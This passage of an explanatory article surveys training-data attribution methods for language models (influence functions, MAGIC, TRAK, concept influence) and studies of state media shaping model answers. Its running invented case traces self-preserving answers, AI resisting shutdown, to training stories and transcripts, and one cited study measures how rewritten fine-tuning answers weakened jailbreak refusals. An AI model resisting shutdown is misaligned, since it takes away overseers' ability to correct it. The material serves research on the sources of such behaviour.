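Here $m$ is the training text, $q$ the test example, and $w_c$ and $\eta_c$ the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint $c$. The practical version therefore compares $m$ and $q$ at several stages of training, but it no longer uses the step at which the model trained on $m$. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that this version gives identical texts identical scores, wherever they appeared in training.

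TracIn also does not account for how later training alters a step's effect. When 10 comes first in the example, the step on it raises $w$ by 5, but only 0.625 of that increase remains at the end. A method that counts only immediate effects would credit the step with all 5.

Methods based on unrolling do follow the change to the end of the run. If a training step shifts the parameters slightly, the next step also has a slightly different gradient, which may undo part of the shift. For plain gradient descent, removing a text from the batch at step $k$ changes the final parameters by approximately

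$$\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla \ell_m(w_k)$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in a batch, $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$, and $T$ the total number of steps. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first factor makes the effect larger when the learning rate is high at the exposure. Each bracket describes how much of the change survives one later step. In the example, every bracket is 0.5. A change of 5 followed by three more steps leaves $5 \times 0.5^3 = 0.625$, which is exactly right.

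The same two forces nearly cancelled out in the OLMo 2 experiment. A formula that contains both can in principle represent timing, but it needs the parameters at every step. As of 2024, the largest fully unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters.

Their own method, **SOURCE**, divides the run into a few segments, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. Within a segment, it treats the gradients and the Hessian as if they varied around a constant average, which it estimates from checkpoints. Thousands of brackets then collapse into a single factor for each direction in parameter space:

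$$e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}$$

Here $\bar\eta$ is the average learning rate in the segment, $K$ is the number of steps and $\sigma$ is the curvature in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, a change shrinks to 0.7% of its original size in a direction with curvature 5, but only to 99% in a direction with curvature 0.01.

SOURCE needed only six checkpoints in the reported experiments, and with a single segment it nearly reduces to the ordinary influence function. But it can distinguish exposures only by segment. It could estimate whether a story mattered more in pretraining or in mid-training, but not whether the story mattered more at step 60,000 than at step 61,000 of the same segment.

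**MAGIC**, by Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the slope exactly for one training run with a fixed seed and batch order. It starts with the gradient of the behaviour at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it calculates the contribution of each text in the batch, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. A text's influence is the sum of its contributions. MAGIC saves only some of the intermediate models and rebuilds the others by repeating the training steps in between, as *GUILD* (2026) explains.

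One such calculation costs three to five times as much as training the model, and it covers the influence of every training text on only one behaviour. For a model like *Olmo 3*, that would be roughly $8 million to $14 million per behaviour. The behaviour may be an average, such as the mean log-probability of self-preserving answers across a whole test, so a single calculation could cover the invented case of the shutdown stories. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the influences for many behaviours at once. These calculations have so far involved fairly small models. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, reports models with up to 2 billion parameters.

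MAGIC also requires that small changes in the weight of a text lead to smooth changes in the model, which many standard training recipes do not guarantee. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is enough, but then the method can't attribute anything to the texts used in those steps. MAGIC computes the slope exactly, but the slope still gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing a text, so for the mean of the four numbers it would also give −1.5.

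*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness of less exact path-following methods. The usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train with AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales each parameter's update. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, then compared it and the usual one with retraining that left out a single example at a single step. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.37 for the usual formula and 0.73 for the AdamW formula.

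Much of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation at each step. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the exposure and the end of training. The estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable for texts seen early in a long run, which are the ones a researcher interested in timing would most want to study.

### When the sign of an influence changes

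Path-following methods reduce a text's influence throughout training to one number. Lee and colleagues instead estimate influence separately at different checkpoints, an approach they call stagewise data attribution. They predict that the influence of one example on another can peak or even change sign when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next.

Since the Hessian is unreliable in the middle of training, another method estimates influence by sampling many slightly different sets of parameters around a given checkpoint and recording the loss on every example under each. Training on one example should help with another if their losses tend to fall together, and hurt if one tends to rise when the other falls. The calculation doesn't need an inverse Hessian or a model that has finished training.

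The researchers first tested the prediction on a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made its answers about "sparrow" worse. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. They also removed examples for short periods only, and the loss changed most when the examples were missing at the estimated peak of their influence.

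Lee and colleagues studied groups of tokens with similar roles in Pythia models. One role is induction, the continuation of a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Captain Ahab" has appeared once, a model can predict "Ahab" the next time it processes "Captain". The influence of induction tokens on each other began to change at about training step 128, grew until around step 30,000 and then declined, in line with earlier findings on when Pythia learns induction. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became harmful.

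Adding up influence over a run can hide such changes. A text that improved a behaviour by 0.03 in one stage and worsened it by 0.03 in another would get a total of zero. That total may be correct for the text's effect on the finished model, but explaining why the behaviour appeared when it did requires the separate values. Each of these describes how sensitive the model is at one checkpoint and doesn't include what later training does to the change. The theory behind them also describes an idealised learning process, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between it and actual training.

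### Predicting from models trained on random subsets

Datamodels dispense with gradients. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the data, and record how each one behaves on a test example. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from the list of included training examples:

$$\hat f(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the subset, and $\theta_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. This approach does not assume that training found the best parameters, and it measures the average effect over many runs instead of the effect on one model.

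*Datamodels* (2022) tested such predictions for image classifiers trained on half of their data. For each new subset, the researchers trained 100 models and averaged their outputs, which matched the predictions almost perfectly. A linear function can therefore describe a very complicated process well. The obstacle, as *DsDm* (2024) notes, is the compute needed to train enough models to fit the function. It has one coefficient for each training example, so a dataset of half a billion documents would require half a billion coefficients.

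*TRAK* (2023) estimates similar scores from a handful of trained models. It replaces each model with a linear approximation around its final parameters, using each example's gradient as its features. For a linear model, a standard formula gives the effect of leaving out one example without retraining. The gradients have too many entries to use directly, so TRAK shortens them by random projection. It then averages the scores over the models. The result closely resembles an influence function, with a small matrix of projected gradients in place of the Hessian.

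These steps reduce accuracy by different amounts. In a test in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation kept 75% to 80% of the most influential examples. Projection reduced accuracy more. The scores ranked the right example as most influential in 68% of cases with 1,350 dimensions, but in only 26% with 450. In the original paper's experiments, however, accuracy eventually fell again as the number of dimensions increased.

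Researchers commonly grade all these methods with the linear datamodelling score, which works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data. Bae and colleagues used 100.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and measure the behaviour.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the scores of the texts in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, and average it over many test examples.

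A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and guessing would score 0. Since only the ranking counts, a method can get a perfect score even if its estimates are wrong. For example, when one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 is removed, the influence function underestimates every change by a quarter but still ranks the four changes correctly.

When random 1% subsets of the data were removed from the instruction training of a 2-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC because the test used one fixed training run, and TRAK is designed to estimate the average over runs. MAGIC's score fell as more data was removed, because a linear approximation becomes less accurate further from its starting point.

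The linear datamodelling score can miss errors that matter for language models. Suppose again that fifty articles report the same election result. A random half of the corpus would leave out all fifty about once in a quadrillion draws, so a datamodel has no example of a model that never learned the result. It would give each article a contribution near zero and predict that removing all fifty changes nothing. The score would not reveal this mistake, because it also tests predictions on random subsets. Detecting it would require removing related texts together, as Nadkarni and colleagues did.

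### Concepts and internal units as targets

Another difficulty is choosing what to use for $f$, which in most studies is the loss on one test example. The gradient of that loss reflects the answer's wording, format and topic as well as the trait being studied, so the top-ranked training texts often just share words with the answer. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled check of influence functions on pretraining data, warns that a high score may come from a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest. The problem of correlated content therefore also arises within the test example.

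Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They start with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as flattery or malice. The direction can come from a linear probe, or from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. If $v$ is the direction and $a(x; w)$ the activations for an input $x$, the score of training text $m$ is

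$$\nabla_w\big(v \cdot a(x; w)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(w)$$

Only the first gradient differs from the one in the ordinary formula. Researchers still choose an input, but they no longer have to choose an answer to represent the trait.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in stages. If they drop the Hessian and ignore how activations depend on parameters, they are left with a comparison between $v$ and the gradient of the training loss at that layer. This is roughly proportional to

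$$v \cdot \big(a(\text{training answer}) - a(\text{model's own answer})\big)$$

The score is high if the training answer shows more of the trait than the answer the model would have written itself. An even simpler version uses only the activations for the training answer. This can mislead, because a training answer that strongly shows the trait gets a high score even if the model already writes that way and would learn little from it.

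Scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, but only 142 with the difference and 57 with the simplest version. In retraining tests on small fine-tuning datasets that cause emergent misalignment, the full method was the best at choosing which examples to remove, and the faster versions often came close to ordinary influence functions.

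In the invented case, researchers could look for a direction that separates self-preserving answers from compliant ones, then score the magazine stories and the published transcripts against it. The scores would depend on how well the direction isolates self-preservation. If the self-preserving answers in the sample were also more emotional, emotional fiction of any kind might rank highly. A text could also strengthen the model's concept of self-preservation without making the model more likely to resist a shutdown.

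Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, go a step further inside the model and ask which texts led a particular component to form. Their main example is the induction head. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated patterns. The method works as follows:

1. Find the component with a test of what it does. For induction heads, the test measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one.
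2. Keep only the parameters that belong to this component.
3. Replace the test loss with a function that measures how well the component does its job.
4. Calculate influence scores with EK-FAC, using only those parameters.

They applied this to the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored all the text from the part of training when the heads appear. The highest-scoring text was very repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database entries and strings of meaningless characters.

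To test the scores, Chen and colleagues repeated that stretch of training with altered data. Excluding the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, while duplicating such texts made them form sooner. Excluding or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect.

Yet the heads eventually reached about the same strength in all versions. Some induction ability developed even when the researchers excluded a random 95% of the texts. The high-scoring texts therefore changed how fast the heads formed, but the ability could come from many parts of the corpus. A comparison of two models halfway through this stretch could show that repetitive text had caused a large difference in their induction heads, while the same comparison at the end of training would show almost no difference.

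## How influence estimates fare when checked

Early studies of influence functions in large language models mostly judged the scores by reading the top-ranked texts. According to *Under the Influence*, Grosse and others found in 2023 that high scores depended more on surface features shared with the test example than on meaning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and others (2024) concluded that when models reason, they draw mainly on texts that show how to carry out a procedure, not texts that state the answer. For factual questions, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

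Reading the texts can't show whether the scores were right, so more recent studies have retrained models to find out.

### Removing a pattern, then searching for it

In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen created cases in which they knew roughly which sentences had taught a model something. For a grammatical pattern, they proceeded as follows:

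1. Find every training sentence that contains the pattern.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test items that only the full-corpus model gets right.
4. Rank training sentences by their influence on those items, and count how many of the top ten contain the pattern.

Each test item is a pair of sentences, such as "I'm not playing anymore" and the ungrammatical "I'm playing anymore". The model gets the item right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Let $I(z, s)$ be the influence of training sentence $z$ on sentence $s$, with $s^+$ for the grammatical sentence and $s^-$ for the other. The main ranking uses the difference

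$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

If a training sentence affects both versions equally, for example because it shares their topic, the effect cancels out. This removes much of the correlated content that makes ordinary influence scores hard to interpret.

The table gives the results for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the percentage of the top ten that contained the pattern. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

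| Pattern (with the ungrammatical version) | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | Items kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars (all cars) | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
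| The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC, which estimates curvature most closely of the three, did best on every pattern. The model trained without the "there are" sentences still got 91% of items right, perhaps because the filter had missed some of those sentences, so K-FAC's best result, 86%, is based on only 69 items.

The test itself may partly explain the low figure for "himself". With the pattern removed, the model got 251 fewer of the 1,000 items right, but 354 items went from right to wrong, so 103 must have gone from wrong to right. The two models also received their data in different orders, and the team trained only one seed. Some of the 354 losses therefore probably had nothing to do with the missing sentences, and no method could have traced them to those sentences. When the team adjusted the probabilities for sentence length, 222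 items remained and K-FAC's share rose to 46%.

The keyword search BM25 scored 100% on "himself" because the two test sentences differ only in that word and the search returns sentences that contain it. BM25 matched K-FAC on the questions and did worse on the other two patterns. It never uses the model, so it gives the same ranking for every model trained on the corpus.

Many of the top-ranked sentences without the full pattern contained part of it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help. These partial matches make the rankings look better than the percentages suggest, but the team did not remove them to test whether they mattered.

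Investigators often have no matching pair of sentences to compare. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there are" and the questions, but not for "himself" or "anymore". Broad behaviours such as flattery rarely have a counterpart that differs in one word, so the results for pairs may overstate how well influence estimates work for such behaviours.

### Facts and the names in them

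The Copenhagen team ran a similar test on facts, using a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They considered 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. For the facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence with both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

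Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts but gained about 160 that the full model had got wrong. The team suggests that removing a name also removes a wrong answer to other questions. Without "Warsaw" as a possible answer, for instance, the model could correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

For the 261 lost facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. The highest share for a model trained on the other corpus was 35%, based on 52 facts. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both.

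Some of these apparent misses may be real causes. The filter had removed many sentences with a single name, so their absence could have contributed to the loss, but they counted as wrong answers. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment supports this possibility, since their models stopped learning facts only when every document that mentioned either name was removed.

Other misses probably come from the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The software divides each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. The experiment can't show how many of the single-name sentences mattered and how many ranked highly for this reason.

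All of these models have the GPT-2 architecture, with at most 356 million parameters. To save compute, the team also scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, adding the relevant sentences when the test was about facts. According to studies the team cites, influential texts resemble the test example in more abstract ways when the model is larger. So in larger models, the share with the exact pattern or both names could fall even if the rankings became more accurate.

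### Leaving out one example at one step

Path-following methods can estimate the narrower effect of leaving one example out of one training step. Deng and colleagues checked the usual formula and their AdamW formula against retraining in four settings. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried in each setting.

| Model and training data | Usual formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | Usual formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
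|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, example instructions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every setting, but at the highest learning rate three of the four correlations stayed below 0.3. The Llama result is the most relevant to current practice, but it may still overstate how accurate the estimates are. The highest learning rate in that test was 0.000006, and ordinary fine-tuning can use rates several times as high.

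Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. In the two image classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual sizes. If this holds for language models, researchers could discard the least reliable scores before acting on a ranking.

The error in these estimates grows over time, which also matters when developers use them to choose training data. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect a set number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect, but beyond some point the extra error outweighs the extra information. In the simple network, the best distance was 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 but only 5 at 0.01. Both are far shorter than a pretraining run, which lasts hundreds of thousands of steps.

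### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the top-ranked examples changes a model's behaviour in the predicted direction. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on 64,000 example conversations. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each conversation affected the probability of short refusals to 300 questions, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world.

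The researchers selected the 1,600 conversations (2.5%) predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then retrained each model after deleting one of these sets, doubling its weight, or replacing its answers with either stock refusals or stock promises to help. For comparison, they made the same changes to random conversations. They kept the data in the same order throughout.

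Deleting conversations that encourage abstention should make abstention rarer, and doubling their weight should make it more common. The actual effects were unstable, sometimes went the wrong way, and were no more consistent than the effects of changing random conversations. Other weights, and sets of 800 and 3,200 conversations, produced no clear pattern either.

Replacing the answers had much larger effects. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on the stock refusals.

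| Model | Original answers | Random set rewritten | "Encouraging" set rewritten | "Discouraging" set rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The gains were largest for the kinds of question used to compute the scores, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything, although they became somewhat more likely to refuse questions they could have answered.

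Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify good places to intervene, even when changing the weight of the original examples does little. For attribution, the deletion results matter more, because rewriting replaces the answers whose effect is in question. Rewriting therefore shows that the scores identified relevant questions, but not that the original answers made the models abstain.

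The deletions may have failed for several reasons. The model may have learned the same behaviour from the remaining 62,400 conversations or from pretraining. Choosing the most extreme of 64,000 noisy scores also favours examples whose influence the method happened to overestimate. Finally, the scores predicted the probability of fixed refusals, whereas the test used another model to judge freely written answers.

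Deleting training data has worked elsewhere, with Kowal and colleagues' small fine-tuning datasets and in Chen and colleagues' work on induction heads. A behaviour that comes mainly from a narrow dataset is probably easier to remove this way than one with many sources.

The advantage of influence-based selection also varied between tests. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On a set of jailbreak prompts, replacing the answers in the "encouraging" set with stock promises to help lowered the model's safety score from 0.79 to 0.33, while replacing random answers lowered it to 0.35. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the score was 0.42 after replacing the "encouraging" answers and 0.63 after replacing random ones. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking again had little effect.

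### Whether different methods agree

If two methods rank the same texts in very different orders, at least one of them must be a poor guide to what retraining would show. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) from a separate model, or word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents in each case.

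Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and those based on gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth then tested for weaker agreement. For each test document, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents and used one method's scores to predict which document in each pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's choices more than 75% of the time. Across families, the only pairings to exceed 65% were between word-overlap and embedding methods.

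Two gradient methods, plain similarity and an influence function with a Hessian, predicted each other's pairwise choices well, although their full rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents. But their prediction model has one input and no constant term, and they fit it separately for each test document, so it can do little more than keep or reverse the other method's order. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero may instead mean that the two methods agree on some test documents and give nearly opposite rankings on others. In that case, someone with scores from only one method could not tell whether the other method agreed on a given test document.

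Implementation details also affect influence estimates. The Copenhagen team compared a version of K-FAC that compresses the test gradients with versions that compress the training gradients. On a small set of 16 test items per pattern, the rank correlations between the versions were only 0.20 to 0.75. Yet the share of correct sentences in each version's top ten was within 6 percentage points of the best version's, so quite different lists can be about equally good.

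The disagreement matters most when money or blame depends on the result. In a dispute over payment for training data, a publisher and a developer could each present a ranking from a published method and reach opposite conclusions. Schoenegger and Roth warn of such selective use. Their comparison can't show which ranking is right, because they didn't retrain any model without the documents.

### Better approximations and larger groups

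The evidence partly supports the argument that many of these failures come from crude approximations. K-FAC beat plain gradient similarity on every grammatical pattern, and the AdamW formula beat the usual one in every setting that Deng and colleagues tried.

The best evidence for influence estimates comes from Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, which scored 0.97 on random 1% subsets in a test where EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues also used EK-FAC for their failed deletions, so those failures may be weak evidence of what an exact calculation could do. A good test would be to repeat their abstention experiment, deleting the examples that MAGIC ranks highest.

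Influence estimates can also be right on average about a group of sentences even when they are poor guides to individual sentences. Suppose sentences with a certain pattern score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher than other sentences. With 10,000 independent scores, the uncertainty in the group's average is about 0.01 standard deviations, so the difference is clear. But a random sentence with the pattern would outrank a random sentence without it only about 53% of the time. In the Copenhagen experiments, sentences with the pattern or fact had a higher average $\Delta I$ than the rest in the large majority of cases, even where few of them reached the top ten. The exceptions were "anymore" with gradient similarity, and "himself" with both gradient similarity and K-FAC.

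An average influence score supports statements such as "sentences of this kind helped", but it is not a measured effect. MAGIC's test measured effects, but only for random subsets, whereas an investigator usually wants to know the effect of a group of similar texts, such as all stories about AI systems that resist shutdown.

### From a ranking to a test

Researchers can use an influence ranking to choose candidates from the training data, but they need an intervention to find out whether those candidates affected the model's behaviour. Different families of methods produce different lists, so it makes sense to draw candidates from more than one, including a keyword search.

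In the invented case, suppose the published transcripts of real models resisting shutdown rank far above the magazine stories in estimated influence. The developer could then retrain the model without the transcripts, and separately without an equal number of random documents of similar length, replacing the removed text with the same unrelated text in both runs. If, over several seeds, the rate of self-preserving answers falls from 30% to 15% without the transcripts but stays near 30% without the random documents, the transcripts were a cause of those answers.

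If the rate stays at 30% in both, the ranking may have been wrong, or the stories may have been enough to produce the behaviour without the transcripts. Removing the stories and transcripts together would help distinguish these explanations. The developer could also rewrite the transcripts so that the models in them accept being shut down. A lower rate would then show that such documents can change the behaviour, but not that the original transcripts had caused it.

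## Tracing the behaviour of deployed models

Companies that sell access to a language model rarely publish its training data, reinforcement learning rewards or checkpoints. Outsiders can question the model, search public corpora that may resemble its data, and run experiments on open models. The developer can search the actual data, examine the rewards, and compare checkpoints. In the spring of 2026, for example, social scientists traced pro-government answers to state-controlled media without access to any developer's data, and OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward.

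### State media in an open corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already affect commercial models by controlling the press, because developers train on the resulting text. They support this with six studies, five of them about China.

The team began with text whose origin they knew. Earlier research had identified 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that appeared to follow scripts from the central government. To these the team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call the combined set state-coordinated media.

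In the first study, they searched for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents using cosine similarity, which is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. They counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

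About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

When Waight and colleagues searched for text from state-coordinated media and from Wikipedia in the same way, state-coordinated media had 12 times as many matches. This is a fairer comparison than their other figure, that the matched documents outnumber pages from the Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That ratio counts copies of state-coordinated media anywhere on the web but leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

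Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the matching text. But a match doesn't prove that a government wrote the page. Many matched pages combined several unrelated pieces, and officials and journalists in China use many standard phrases. The search also can't count the critical articles that censors removed or that nobody dared to write, although their absence may affect a model as much as the scripted articles do.

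### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Commercial developers might have filtered out such text, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that were typical of the rest. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's completion differed from the real ending in fewer than about 40% of the characters.

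The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as high a rate as for ordinary web phrases. Results were similar with 30-word phrases and with short paragraphs chosen at random.

Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess the endings without having seen them. To check this, the researchers looked up how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of CulturaX and calculated the entropy of the continuations:

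$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of cases in which the opening continued in the $i$-th way. $H$ is zero if the opening always continues the same way, and rises as the continuations become more varied. The median $H$ was 0.836 for the state-media openings and 0.002 for the ordinary ones. Only about 6% of the state-media openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The state-media phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models completed them at least as often as the ordinary phrases.

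The researchers think the models memorised these phrases because state media repeat them so much. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, since the typical state-media opening appeared 89 times in the sample and the typical ordinary one 3,469 times. Perhaps many of the ordinary phrases are website boilerplate that commercial developers filter out, or perhaps commercial corpora contain more state media than CulturaX does. Either way, the completions suggest that the training data contained the phrases, but not that the phrases changed any answer about politics.

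### Adding state media to an open model

The third study is the only one in which the researchers controlled what a model trained on. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of document:

1. news articles that followed government scripts
2. other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones on broad topic, year and length
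3. ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched on length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

The team trained each version on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most 33 million tokens in total. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 examples and gave each one the same short instruction training, mostly in English. GPT-4o then compared each checkpoint's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had only the instruction training. If the extra documents made no difference, each model should give the more favourable answer about half the time.

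After further training on the first 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The models trained on scripted news and on other state-controlled news both answered no, but the first called China a democracy and the second described its political system as a hybrid.

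The effect was weaker in English but strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore many tokens, with simplified Chinese. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

This is good evidence that scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. The evidence that scripting itself matters is weaker. The matching used categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have covered party leaders more often than the other articles. The confidence intervals also reflect variation between questions but not between training runs, a weakness shared by Tice and colleagues' tests of AI discourse.

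One of the paper's referees objected that commercial models train on state media mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas the small model's extra training in the experiment used almost only state media. Waight and colleagues replied that state media make up a large share of Chinese text about leaders and institutions, but agreed that the experiment is only suggestive.

The timing of the added documents is a further problem, because they came after all the original pretraining, and in several insertion studies late exposures left the strongest traces. The same researchers acknowledge this in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers in Good Authority. A commercial model trained on the same articles early in a long run might change much less. Mixing the articles evenly into a full pretraining run would show how much of the effect depends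 on their timing.

### The same question in two languages

If the language of the training text matters, a commercial model trained on Chinese state media should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each answer into the other language. Nine research assistants then compared the answers in the same language, without knowing which had been translated. On average, 75.3% of them judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable when the question was about China, compared with 52.8% for other questions.

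The comparison with questions about other countries works like a difference-in-differences analysis. If GPT-3.5 were simply more positive in Chinese, it should also have been more positive about those countries. Subtracting the figure for other countries from the figure for China leaves a gap of 22.5 percentage points that is specific to China. However, the other questions covered both Western democracies and countries such as Russia and North Korea, and their individual results fell into two groups, one well above 50% and one well below. The average near 50% may therefore hide real differences.

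The researchers extended the test to more models, using a separate set of questions and language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For some of these models, answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea. Correcting the judgements with a sample of human labels changed the results little.

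The fifth study used questions from real users. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model tested was again more favourable in Chinese. The effect therefore does not depend on how the researchers worded their questions, although WildChat's users are not a random sample of the public.

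These audits varied the language of the prompt and kept the question the same, so they show that asking in Chinese changes the answer. Because nobody varied the models' training data, the audits do not establish why.

### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues asked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government could influence much of the text in that language. For each country, they asked four models roughly 134 questions about its politics, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

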